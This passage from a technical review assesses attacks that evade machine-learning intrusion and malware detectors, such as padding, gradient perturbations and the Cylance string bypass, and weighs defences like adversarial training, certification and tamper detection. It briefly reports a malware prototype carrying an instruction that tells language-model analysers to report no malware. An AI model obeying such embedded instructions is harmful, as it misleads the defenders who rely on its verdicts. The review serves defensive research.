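| Neural network | Attacks detected | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| CNN | Accuracy | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| CNN | Attacks detected | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| SVM | Accuracy | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| SVM | Attacks detected | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy recovered to more than 90% after one retraining, for every model and every attack. This is a substantial effect for a routine that many owners would follow anyway. Despite this accuracy, the neural network missed about 10% of attacks after one day and 14% after two, compared with none before the attack.

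The CNN's drop in accuracy also exaggerates the original damage from the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy altered every flow in the test set, including harmless ones that an intruder couldn't change. The published figures imply that the CNN wrongly flagged about 75% of the harmless flows under PGD. The attack hid only 8% of hostile flows from the CNN, so most of the recovery in its accuracy came from fewer false alarms.

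The SVM's complete recovery is surprising, because an old perturbation usually becomes harmless to a linear model only if the weights change a great deal. In the toy detector, with weights of 2.0, −1.0 and 1.5, a perturbation of 0.1 in each feature lowers the score by 0.45. If retraining changes the weights to 1.8, −1.2 and 1.4, the same perturbation still lowers the score by 0.44.

They may have done so here because the experiment was short. If each day supplies the same amount of data, the second day makes up half of the training data and the third day makes up a third. The dataset also contains different attacks on different days. For a detector already trained on a year of traffic, one more day would make up about 0.3% of the data, and the model might hardly change overnight. Training only on the latest traffic would change the model more, but it could then stop detecting older attacks.

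elShehaby and Matrawy also did not test an attacker who uses gradients from the current model, or one who looks for a single perturbation that works on several days' models. Someone who obtained the model's details on Monday, perhaps through a stolen account, might well obtain them again on Tuesday. Calculating a new FGSM perturbation takes a fraction of a second, so the protection depends on how long the attacker takes to get the new model.

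They suggest that, against a model that keeps changing, a calculated perturbation may be little better than random noise. But they don't report a comparison with random changes of the same size, as in Zaro's experiment, which would be needed to test this. They also expect retraining to have little effect on blind padding, which doesn't use gradients. Retraining would therefore protect least against the attack they consider most practical, and it gives an attacker a chance to poison the training data.

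A model update can even make some attacks succeed that failed before. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call these cases negative flips. Suppose 200 of 1,000 altered inputs fool the old model and only 150 fool the new one. Even so, 40 of those 150 may be inputs that the old model classified correctly. An attacker who kept the failed attempts could try them again after each update.

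Angioni and colleagues found negative flips in image classifiers, even when the update improved robustness overall. Their attacks used current knowledge of each model. elShehaby and Matrawy think negative flips could also occur when the attacker's knowledge of the model is outdated, but their figures are averages, which can't show whether any individual flow changed from detected to missed.

### What attackers have been found doing

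In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers use simple tactics against learned systems, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to defences from adversarial machine learning research. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

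Apruzzese and colleagues then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which used deep learning to recognise fake web pages. In July 2022 the detector flagged 9,000 pages as uncertain and passed them to human experts. The researchers found that the vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. A small sample of the rest contained tricks that had been known for decades.

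The evidence can miss successful attacks. The researchers examined only pages the detector was uncertain about, so the 9,000 would not include a page it confidently classified as harmless. Incident databases include only attacks that somebody noticed, and a successful evasion raises no alert. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

They give two reasons why attackers might not bother. One is that a model is usually only part of a larger system. Facebook's spam defence has several layers that mix learned and other methods, and the first layers block bulk activity such as repeated queries. The final verdict takes time and depends on more than one layer, so the sender gets little useful feedback. If three independent layers each catch 70% of spam, 2.7% gets through. An attacker who completely evades one layer raises that only to 9%. Grosse,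 Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, also note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice the models are part of larger systems.

The other reason is the time and money an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so saving queries may have taken more human time. Researchers rarely count that time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included human effort.

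This argument has probably weakened since 2022, because language models can now do some of the work. Masukawa and colleagues, for example, used them to plan and write attacks on simulated defenders.

The contest also shows that people can fool a learned detector without calculating anything. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, then tries many candidates and keeps the best. The paper notes that an attacker could choose the changes at random instead. Random changes would probably take more attempts but require only a score from the detector or a good copy of it.

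*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient-based perturbations take a lot of resources for little benefit, because these attacks are impractical against a network intrusion detection system. This is a reasonable argument against defences that stop only gradient attacks, but a much weaker one against defences that also stop changes made blindly or by trial and error.

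### Commercial products that researchers have fooled

The best-known case involves CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. In 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber studied a copy of the product and found that its model was strongly biased in favour of one computer game. When they added a list of text strings to malicious files, the product usually classified the files as harmless. The strings didn't affect what the malware did, and the same list worked on many different files, so it was in effect a universal perturbation.

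According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even at the lower rate, an unskilled attacker could have used the method on any malware they had.

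Cylance issued a patch within three days. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and to make similar ones harder to find. But it judged that the remaining features "almost certainly" still allowed enough tampering, and that the same method of analysis would probably work on other products.

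This case is a strong counterexample to the claim that outsiders can't learn enough about a commercial detector, but it applies less directly to network detectors. Anyone with a copy of an antivirus product can test files in private and read the verdicts, and the same model may protect every customer. elShehaby and Matrawy note that a purchased NIDS can behave differently at each site because of its settings. An attacker's copy will be a poorer guide to the target's system if the product also learns from each customer's traffic, but buying a copy could reveal much of what the attacker needs if the supplier ships the same fixed model to everyone.

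MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, distinguishes researchers' exercises from incidents. The table lists entries on learned security systems.

| Year | Target | What happened | MITRE's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cylance antivirus | Researchers added strings to malicious files | Exercise |
| 2019 | Proofpoint email filter | Researchers built a copy of the model and used it to get emails past the real one | Exercise |
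| 2020 | Palo Alto Networks traffic detector | The company's researchers evaded a model similar to their own product | Exercise |
| 2021 | Kaspersky malware model | The company's researchers evaded it while knowing only its features | Exercise |
| 2022 | Commercial phishing detector | Phishers altered brand logos by hand | Incident |
| 2025 | Language models that analyse malware | A malware prototype contained an instruction to report no malware | Incident |

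The exercises show that people with time and some knowledge can evade commercial models, but neither incident was a clear success for the attacker. The altered logos fooled the component that compared a page's appearance with known brands, but other components flagged the pages. Check Point Research found that the instruction in the malware prototype had no effect on the language models it tested. GuardBreaker is not publicly known to have worked against a commercial product either.

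MITRE also lists a possible case of poisoning. In 2020, McAfee found that someone had uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service through which security companies share malware samples. Some of the copies could not run, but they still received the same ransomware label. A detector trained on them could learn from files that were never a threat. MITRE doesn't identify who uploaded the copies or say whether any detector became less accurate.

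In ATLAS, MITRE rates the general technique of evading an AI model as "Realized". This does not by itself show that attackers regularly fool learned intrusion detectors, because the technique also covers face recognition. In one incident filed under it, a man wore wigs to match forged driving licences, got past an identity check and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed earlier ATLAS entries and other cases that researchers had described as real, and found that some came from academics with no malicious purpose and others would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

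### How far to trust the test data

The laboratory evidence also has problems, beginning with the age of the data. Zaro (2026) and Nassiri and colleagues (2026) used CIC-IDS2017. elShehaby and Matrawy, Zhang and colleagues, and Ennaji and colleagues used CSE-CIC-IDS2018. *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, a September 2026 paper on concept drift, still cites both datasets. They contain staged attacks and simulated office traffic, and a model that performs well on them has not been tested against the eight or nine years of change in software and criminal tools since they were made.

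Both datasets also contain errors. elShehaby and Matrawy cite and agree with a 2022 study in which Liu and colleagues found numerous faults in how CSE-CIC-IDS2018's features were computed and its flows labeled. A 2021 study by Engelen and colleagues examined the problems in CIC-IDS2017.

Wrong labels can distort a measurement of evasion in either direction. If 50 of the 1,000 flows labelled as attacks in a test set are harmless, a perfect detector would appear to miss 5% of attacks. A model that has learned to repeat the labelling errors would score better. If a perturbation then made that model classify the 50 flows correctly, researchers would count 50 evasions although no attack had got through.

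Extreme values can also lead two studies to report the same limit on the same dataset but test attacks of very different sizes. elShehaby and Matrawy found that four records among millions extended the range of one feature, the longest packet from the server, to about 6,000 bytes. After they removed outliers, its range was 0 to 1,500. Zhang and colleagues limited each change to 0.04 of a feature's range, which for this feature would allow a change of 240 bytes in the original data but only 60 in the cleaned data.

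The proportion of hostile traffic also matters. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment, about half the flows in the test set were hostile. Before any adversarial changes, their neural network wrongly flagged about 0.5% of harmless flows. That rate is low for a balanced test, but it would produce about 50,000 false alerts a day on a network with 10 million harmless flows a day. Raising the threshold to reduce false alerts would probably make evasion easier, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

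These weaknesses are common in the field. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues observed in 2022 that most papers on attacks against network intrusion detection systems did not discuss how realistic the attacks were. In *Understanding the adversary*, a survey in *Computer Science Review*, Espindola, Santin, Casimiro and colleagues (2026) classified 94 studies from 2022 to 2025 by their attacks, datasets, measurements and reproducibility. They found a persistent bias towards changing features directly, results that depended on particular datasets, and overly optimistic assumptions about what attackers know. Most evaluations also focused on evasion and gave less attention to other attacks, such as poisoning.

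Espindola and colleagues did find some improvement, including better reproducibility and more realistic data from industrial systems and connected devices. But 94 studies that share the same assumptions provide much less evidence than 94 independent tests. If most of them give the attacker direct access to the features, their agreement that detectors are fragile is weak evidence that an intruder who can change only packets would succeed. The same datasets can also make a detector look safer than it is, such as when researchers test it only against attacks that resemble its training data.

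## Making detectors harder to fool

Adversarial training, one of the most widely used defences against evasion, trains a model on altered attacks. Tests that use only similar attacks can therefore exaggerate its benefit. A detector's owners can also remove the inputs that an attacker controls, design the model to limit how much a change can affect its score, or combine several models. These methods don't repair poisoned training data; the robust statistics described earlier are better suited to that.

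### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the training process. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it in 2017, training looks for the internal numbers θ that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made it as high as possible:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The average is over the training examples, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those that change each feature by at most ε.

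For each small batch of examples, the software attacks the current model with a method such as PGD and replaces the inputs with their altered versions, keeping the true labels. It then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on those versions and repeats the process on the next batch, this time attacking the adjusted model. If PGD takes ten steps, each batch needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

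For the toy detector with weights of 2.0, −1.0 and 1.5, the worst change of 0.1 per feature always lowers the score by 0.45, so adversarial training counts an attack that scores 0.4 as missed. Training can raise the scores of attacks, which may cause more false alarms, or shrink the weights, which makes less use of the evidence. Either way, the protection covers only the permitted changes. An attacker who moves each feature by 0.2 can lower the original detector's score by 0.9.

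Adversarial training can make a detector much harder to fool with the attack used in training. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a model that correctly labelled 95.3% of unaltered flows and 94.6% of flows altered with FGSM. Before adversarial training, it apparently labelled 39.4% of the FGSM-altered flows correctly. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, tested attacks that had to preserve some of the relations between features. Adversarial training cut the success rate of ZOO from 19.8% to 0.8% and that of the Carlini-Wagner attack from 59.7% to 3.9%. Producing 12,666 altered examples took 40 to 44 minutes per attack.

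Results vary more when one model has to withstand many attacks. Alatawi retrained the detection models on flows altered by eight attack methods, and the attacks' average success rate fell from 56% to 25%. (The paper's abstract gives the starting rate as 41%, but the detection rates in its tables imply about 56%.) After retraining, PGD succeeded 5% of the time and FGSM 3%, while ZOO still succeeded 44% and the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner 39%.

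Even these figures may be too favourable. Alatawi prepared all the altered flows in advance on one surrogate, instead of attacking each model as it learned, and labelled them as a separate class, "adversarial". A separate classifier identified the attack method with 97% accuracy, and was almost perfect for PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and ZOO. This suggests that the methods left recognisable traces, perhaps combinations of values that real traffic never has, and that the retrained models learned to detect those traces, so they might miss an attack that leaves different ones.

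In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) trained Android malware detectors on apps from 2021, then updated them every month until the end of 2024 with labels for 400 new apps. The simulated attacker knew each month's model and disguised malware by adding up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps. Including the disguised apps in the monthly updates amounted to adversarial training against an attacker who keeps adapting. For DRMD, the most accurate of the earlier detectors, the share of detected malware that the attacker could hide fell from 100% to 26%, but for LightGBM it fell only to 81%.

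The choice of permitted changes also matters when training detectors on network traffic, because training on impossible flows would use some of the model's capacity on attacks that nobody can send. Mukhef (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Network IDS (Structured Data)*, trained a transformer on altered flows that stayed within valid ranges and followed protocol rules. The transformer consistently outperformed tree ensembles under attacks with the same constraints, and its accuracy on unaltered traffic remained competitive.

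Owners would probably have to retrain their detectors as traffic changes. When Zaro trained a CNN on earlier traffic and tested it on later traffic from the same dataset, its detection rate under attack was 80.3%, compared with 90.9% when the training and test flows came from the same period. Average results can also obscure poor performance on particular types of attack. In tests by Raj and colleagues, similar perturbations cut the F1 score by up to 78% for reconnaissance and by 0.04% for brute-force attacks.

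### Removing features that attackers control

If a detector doesn't use packet size, padding packets can't change its output. The Perturb-ability Score, by elShehaby and Matrawy, rates how easily an attacker could alter each feature of a network flow by modifying real traffic. The score is the geometric mean of five factors.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Role in the protocol | 0 for addresses, ports, protocol and similar fields; otherwise 1 |
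| Number of possible values | 0.5 for two values, rising to 1 at 255; 0 if there is only one |
| Correlated features | 0.5 + 0.5/2ᵏ, where k is the number of correlated features |
| Attacker's access | 1 for traffic the attacker sends; 0 for replies and for counts across several flows, unless they depend on what the attacker sends |
| Effect on the whole flow | 0.5 for means and standard deviations; otherwise 1 |

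Suppose the longest gap between the packets a client sends can take many values and is correlated with two other features. Its third factor is 0.625 and the others are 1, so it scores 0.91. If mean packet size is correlated with three other features, its third factor is 0.5625 and its last is 0.5, so it scores 0.78. A destination port scores 0 because its first factor is 0.

elShehaby and Matrawy treat 0.87 and above as easy to change and 0 as resistant. In a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 31 of 88 features were easy to change and 38 were resistant. Four types of model trained only on resistant features did almost as well as before. The largest drop in F1 on this dataset was 0.0002, and on UNSW-NB15 it was 0.003, from 0.957 to 0.954 for a CNN.

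The blind padding attack of Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi was also tried on recorded malware traffic. Before the models were limited to resistant features, the attack succeeded on 22.5% of TCP flows and 39.4% of UDP flows against an SVM, and on 38.4% of UDP flows against a CNN. It never worked against a random forest or a simple neural network. With only resistant features, all four models withstood the attack and had F1 scores between 0.989 and 1 on unaltered traffic.

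The success rate is zero almost by definition, because padding mostly changes features that the new models don't receive. The result confirms that the score identified the right features for this attack, but it is weak evidence that the models would resist an attacker who changes something else. The loss of accuracy may also be small because the datasets are easy and almost any selection of features does well on them.

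An owner who can't retrain a model can replace its easily changed features with fixed, typical values at run time. This also stopped the padding attack, but the SVM then detected only 31% of ordinary malicious flows because it had learned to rely on the missing information. After some recalibration, its F1 score for malicious traffic recovered from 0.44 to 0.82.

The main difficulty is deciding what an attacker can change. elShehaby and Matrawy treat the destination port as fixed, since changing it would break the connection. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, includes the port and TCP flags among the features an attacker sets directly, while Zaro left the flags unchanged in every attack. What an attacker can change depends on the intrusion. Someone attacking a company's web server must use the port it listens on, but a thief sending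 stolen files to their own server can choose any port and rent the server in any country. Some of elShehaby and Matrawy's models used the destination's region as a feature, though the padding experiment excluded addresses.

### Scores that additions can't lower

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes an alternative that keeps only features an attacker can increase but not decrease, and uses a monotonic classifier, whose score never falls when those features rise. If every chosen feature of x′ is at least as large as that of x, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

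The early spam attack worked because innocent words had negative weights and could bring a score of 4 down to 2.7. In a monotonic filter no word has a negative weight, so the advertisement keeps its 4 points however many words the sender adds. But the filter also cannot count ordinary words in a message's favour, so it may block a colleague's note about winning a prize. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that one early monotonic malware classifier lost 13% of its detection rate.

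The rule can also require that suspicion fall only as a feature's value rises. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) gives the example of an account's number of followers. Under this rule, a spammer who wants to exploit that feature has to buy followers.

Herzog and colleagues reduced the drawbacks of monotonicity with a detector called MalSets. An ordinary neural network adds up the contributions of an app's features, so one malicious feature that contributes 3 and ten harmless ones that contribute −0.4 each give a total of −1. MalSets keeps only the largest contribution, which is still 3. Adding features could still raise a different internal value that the last layer treats as a sign of harmlessness, so MalSets gives that layer no negative weights. It also uses a text encoder to read features absent from the training data, whereas the other detectors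 use a fixed list of 10,000 features.

The middle and last columns of the table both cover a white-box attacker. The monthly updates include the attacker's disguised apps only in the last column.

| Detector | F1, no attack | Detected malware that the attacker hid | F1, disguised malware in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.38 | 100% | 0.09 |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 0.24 | 0% | 0.24 |
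| DRMD | 0.44 | 100% | 0.32 |
| MalSets with an unrestricted last layer | 0.48 | 96.5% | 0.37 |
| MalSets | 0.38 | 0% | 0.38 |

The zeros follow from the mathematics and would hold for any other additions. But they count only malware that the detector had already caught, and an F1 score of 0.38 means that it missed a lot of malware, raised many false alarms, or both. Restricting the last layer lowers the F1 score by a fifth when nobody attacks. Under attack, the restricted version scores only slightly higher than the unrestricted one, 0.38 against 0.37. The difference grows if the attacker keeps adding code until the detector's confidence is too high for the app to be sent to an analyst, because the unrestricted version's score then falls to 0.30.

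The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who removes or obscures malicious features, and Herzog and colleagues note that monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning. They used precomputed effects of each code fragment on the features. This is enough to measure scores, but it doesn't test every disguised app on a phone.

Monotonic detectors suit network traffic less well. Extra packets can only raise a flow's packet count and total bytes, but they can lower its average packet size, so a monotonic detector would have to drop that feature or handle it separately. A detector that relied on totals would also rate a nightly backup of 10,000 packets as more suspicious than a data theft of 40 packets. An attacker could split one connection into several smaller ones, so that each flow has lower totals than the original.

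### Certifying a distance

A certificate guarantees that no change within a stated distance can alter a particular verdict. Randomised smoothing, the method behind the certified response policies described earlier, can provide one for almost any classifier. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often. If p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of that class and p₂ an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, the verdict holds for every change with an L2 size below

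R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −1.28, and R is about 0.32.

A small shift of the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the old cloud overlaps the new one. In the worst case, a shift of 0.32 (1.28 times σ, the noise's standard deviation) reduces the winning class's probability from 90% to 50%. More noise can give a larger certified radius, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. The certificate shows that a verdict is stable, not that it is correct, so even a missed intrusion can have one.

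Distance in feature space is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Suppose software scales each feature's possible range to run from 0 to 1. Moving from port 80 to port 443 is then a change of about 0.006, well within the radius of 0.32, while switching one TCP flag from 0 to 1 is a change of 1. Scaling by each feature's usual spread doesn't remove the problem. In Zaro's experiment, a budget of 0.5 let the middle half of the changeable features grow by factors of 2.4 to 13.

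*BARS local robustness certification for deep learning based traffic analysis systems* adapted smoothing to traffic in 2023. BARS fits the shape and amount of noise to the model's decision boundary, and it gave larger guaranteed distances than earlier methods on three traffic analysis systems. But *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) reports that changes to the traffic itself still often evaded two detectors protected by BARS. Changes such as inserting packets moved the features further than the certificates covered, so the attacks succeeded even though the proofs were sound.

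*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a later method that works with many types of model and many ways of representing a flow. It starts from changes to packets and distinguishes additive changes, such as padding and delays, from discrete ones, such as inserting a dummy packet. These changes describe what a sender can do more closely than a distance between lists of features does.

Li, by contrast, kept the distance but added noise only to features an attacker can control directly. The classifiers were two 8-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA3 and Qwen3, which received each flow's features as text. The table gives results for σ = 0.25. Each row covers 120 to 168 flows, 40 from each class except one class in RT-IoT2022 that had only 8.

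| Dataset and model | Correct, no attack | Correct and certified to 0.05 | Correct and certified for 0.05 per feature | No certified verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 82% | 76% | 69% | 8% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 79% | 68% | 55% | 14% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 88% | 82% | 65% | 3% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 36% | 4% | 3% | 78% |
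| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 42% | 10% | 4% | 60% |

The two middle columns differ because an attacker who changes 14 features by 0.05 each moves the input a Euclidean distance of 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19. A certificate for a distance of 0.05 therefore doesn't cover that attacker, even though each feature changes by only 0.05.

Most of the benefit came from training the models on noisy flows. Without such training, certified accuracy on the first two datasets was 14% to 57%. With it, accuracy on unaltered CIC-IDS-2018 flows fell slightly, from about 84% to 79–82%. Using four noisy copies of each RT-IoT2022 training flow instead of two raised certified accuracy on that dataset to 76% and 69%. Limiting the noise to controllable features mattered less. It added 4 to 19 percentage points when the rival model had also trained on its own kind of noise. An apparent gain of 72 points in another comparison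 was over a rival without that training.

Li argues that the certificates are safe for TCP flags because a change of 0.15 or less is too small to flip one. But that only limits what the certificate covers, and an attacker can make larger changes. Li classified 200 noisy copies of each flow to estimate p₁. Even if all 200 agree, they support a probability of only 96.6% at the chosen confidence level, which caps the radius at about 0.46 when σ is 0.25, less than half the distance needed to flip a single flag.

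The method also takes a lot of computation because the language model must classify 200 copies of each flow, plus 20 more to pick the leading class. On a network with 10 million flows a day, certifying every flow would take 2.2 billion model runs daily. A smaller classifier would need far less computation, or the owner could certify only the most important flows.

### Combining several models

An ensemble of detectors is harder to fool if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three detectors each miss 30% of altered attacks, independently. At least two of them miss the same attack 21.6% of the time, so a majority vote misses fewer attacks than any single detector. If all three miss the same attacks, the vote still misses 30%.

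Majority voting among detectors does worse than a single detector when a perturbation transfers so well that it usually fools most of them. If three detectors each independently miss 80% of altered attacks, the majority vote misses 89.6%, because a lone correct detector is outvoted.

In Alatawi's results, combining models into ensembles did not make detectors harder to fool on average. Across all eight attacks, the average success rate was 52% to 60% against the three types of ensemble and 56% against single models. PGD and FGSM, which already fooled most single models, succeeded against the ensembles up to 98% and 95% of the time. JSMA and the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner, which transferred poorly, succeeded only 13% and 9% of the time. The ensembles combined nine models that had done well on unaltered traffic. Once altered flows were present, their average balanced accuracy, which gives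 harmless and hostile traffic equal weight, was 87%, compared with 91% for LightGBM alone.

Seven of the nine members were tree-based, and another was the surrogate on which Alatawi had prepared the attacks. An ensemble of less similar models might do better, but an attacker can also prepare a perturbation on several surrogates at once. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports that one image attack prepared on two networks together fooled seven defended models 84.3% of the time on average. Traffic is more constrained than images, so that rate may not apply to it. Members that examine different evidence, such as network flows and host records, should be harder to fool together, because padding a packet doesn't change the host's record of which program sent it.

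Alatawi obtained the best result by combining many LightGBM models trained on altered flows. Balanced accuracy was 98% across unaltered harmless, unaltered hostile and altered flows, and the average attack success rate fell to 3%. ZOO succeeded 27% of the time, and the other seven attacks never succeeded. But Alatawi prepared all eight attacks on the original surrogate, before building the ensemble. An attacker who knew about the ensemble could train a copy of it and prepare new perturbations on that copy, and the 3% doesn't measure how often those would succeed.

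## Detecting altered inputs and testing the defences

A defender can add a tamper detector, a second program that looks for signs that somebody has altered the input. Unlike adversarial training and certification, this leaves the classifier unchanged. The detector might flag traffic that a model of normal activity reproduces badly, inputs on which several models disagree, features that contradict one another, or a series of near-identical queries.

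### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder learns to compress normal traffic and rebuild it. Suppose normal flows average 300 bytes per packet, so the autoencoder can store one number instead of both the packet count and the byte count. It returns a flow of 40 packets and 12,000 bytes almost unchanged. If an attacker pads that flow to 20,000 bytes, the autoencoder might return 50 packets and 15,000 bytes. The difference between the input and the rebuilt version is the reconstruction error.

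Some intrusion detectors use this error as their alert score. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, looked for signs that an attacker had manipulated the score. They used an existing attack, PANDA, which turns 235 packets into a square picture. Each row is a packet, and each column is one bit of its addresses, ports, length or timing. The conversion is reversible, so an attacker can apply FGSM to the picture and turn it back into packets. PANDA changes only the 32 columns that record the time since the previous packet.

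Their first detector, the Residual Localisation Detector (RLD), measures where the error lies:

S = error in the 32 timing columns ÷ error in all 235 columns

An evenly spread error would give S = 0.136, and RLD flags anything at or above 0.160. For internet-connected cameras, S averaged about 0.04 before alteration and 0.32 after. For ARP spoofing, in which one machine impersonates another on a local network, S rose only from 0.12 to 0.19. The other detector, Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency (FPC), trains a small autoencoder on the timing bits alone and flags any window of 235 packets that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

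| | RLD | FPC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered windows tested | 39,058 | 1,342 |
| Unaltered windows wrongly flagged | 2 | 1 |
| Altered windows tested | 39,058 | 1,342 |
| Altered windows missed | 111 | 19 |
| Share of altered windows detected | 99.7% | 98.6% |

RLD performed well below its averages on one smart light bulb, where it detected only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service probes.

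A bigger problem is that nobody could have sent the altered pictures that RLD examined. Each pixel starts as a bit, but the attack used ε = 0.5, which leaves many pixels halfway between 0 and 1. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the pictures as packets, they had to round the times to whole microseconds, and the reconstruction error returned almost to its original level. FPC worked on these saved packets, which made its task harder, but the changes no longer did much to hide the attack from the intrusion detector.

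The attack also seems to push the error in the wrong direction. This intrusion detector treats a high error as suspicious, so an attacker needs to lower it. The published formula raises it, and the error peaked at ε = 0.5. Bunzel and Siwakoti don't report how many altered windows got past the intrusion detector. An attack that lowered the error might also escape RLD. Suppose an attack window has a total error of 100, with 12 of it in the timing columns. If the attacker cuts the 12 to 4, S falls from 0.12 to 0.04, even further below the threshold.

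Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed the attacker didn't know about either detector. They acknowledge that an attacker could alter fields other than timing and that the thresholds would probably need resetting on another network.

*NIDS-DA* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) trains an autoencoder only on "non-functional" features, which an attacker can change without spoiling the attack. In a denial-of-service attack, for example, the number of failed logins is non-functional, while timing is functional. According to a summary in *基于深度学习的NIDS对抗样本检测与防御技术* (袁, 2025), a classifier first labels each flow, and the autoencoder then checks the flows labelled benign and flags any whose error is above the average for normal flows. In tests on three datasets with five attack methods, including FGSM and PGD, it caught every altered flow and raised fewer false alarms than an autoencoder trained on all the features.

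That threshold looks too low for a busy network. If the errors of normal flows were spread evenly around their average, half of those flows would raise an alarm. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would require 999 of every 1,000 normal flows to have below-average errors. The researchers also calculated the average from normal flows in the test set, which a working system would not have in advance.

RLD and FPC monitor only timing, so they could miss a change in packet length. NIDS-DA ignores timing in denial-of-service attacks, so it could miss attacks like Phantom State, which hid slow ones by shifting packets by a second or less. In *Inter-layer autoencoder for mitigating evasion attacks against network intrusion detection systems*, D'Angelo, Ficco and Palmieri (2026) also report catching every altered flow, on one dataset and under their own assumptions about the attacker.

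### Disagreement between models

A perturbation made for one model may have less effect on another, so a sudden disagreement between models can be a sign of tampering. *MANDA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares the classifier's label with a second label based on where the input lies among known examples. It also checks whether the input is unusually close to the decision boundary.

Detecting altered inputs can be slow. When Kumar and colleagues tested MANDA against NetDiffuser, MANDA took 50 minutes to process 2,000 flows, or 1.5 seconds each. At that speed, processing 10 million flows a day would require about 174 computers like the one they used, all running continuously.

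*AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) combines three signals: how much six models disagree, how uncertain their joint verdict is, and how far the flow lies from normal traffic. Individually, the signals scored between 0.138 and 0.549, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Olukola and Rahimi conclude that no single signal is good enough. But a score of 0.138 means that the signal is usually wrong, and reversing it would give 0.862. The complete system, which weights the signals according to the apparent type of attack, averaged 0.942.

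The results at a fixed threshold are much worse. Olukola and Rahimi set the threshold to flag 10% of unaltered flows, but in a later test the system flagged only 2.4% of FGSM inputs and 1.8% of PGD inputs. Flagging 10% of flows at random would have caught more. The six models still classified about 95% of these altered inputs correctly, so most of them did little harm. The system also lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic from 98.3% to 96.3%.

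### Checking the arithmetic

A consistency check looks for feature values that can't occur together. Zaro found eight arithmetic relations between features that held for every unaltered test flow. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke at least one relation, so the check would have caught them with no false alarms on the unaltered flows.

A consistency check takes little computation, but it works only against someone who edits the feature values directly. An intruder who sends real packets will normally pass it, because the system computes consistent features from whatever arrives. An attacker who edits features can correct the related values too, and the attack remains almost as effective. Consistency checks are therefore more useful for finding impossible flows in an experiment than for finding intruders.

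### Watching for repeated probing

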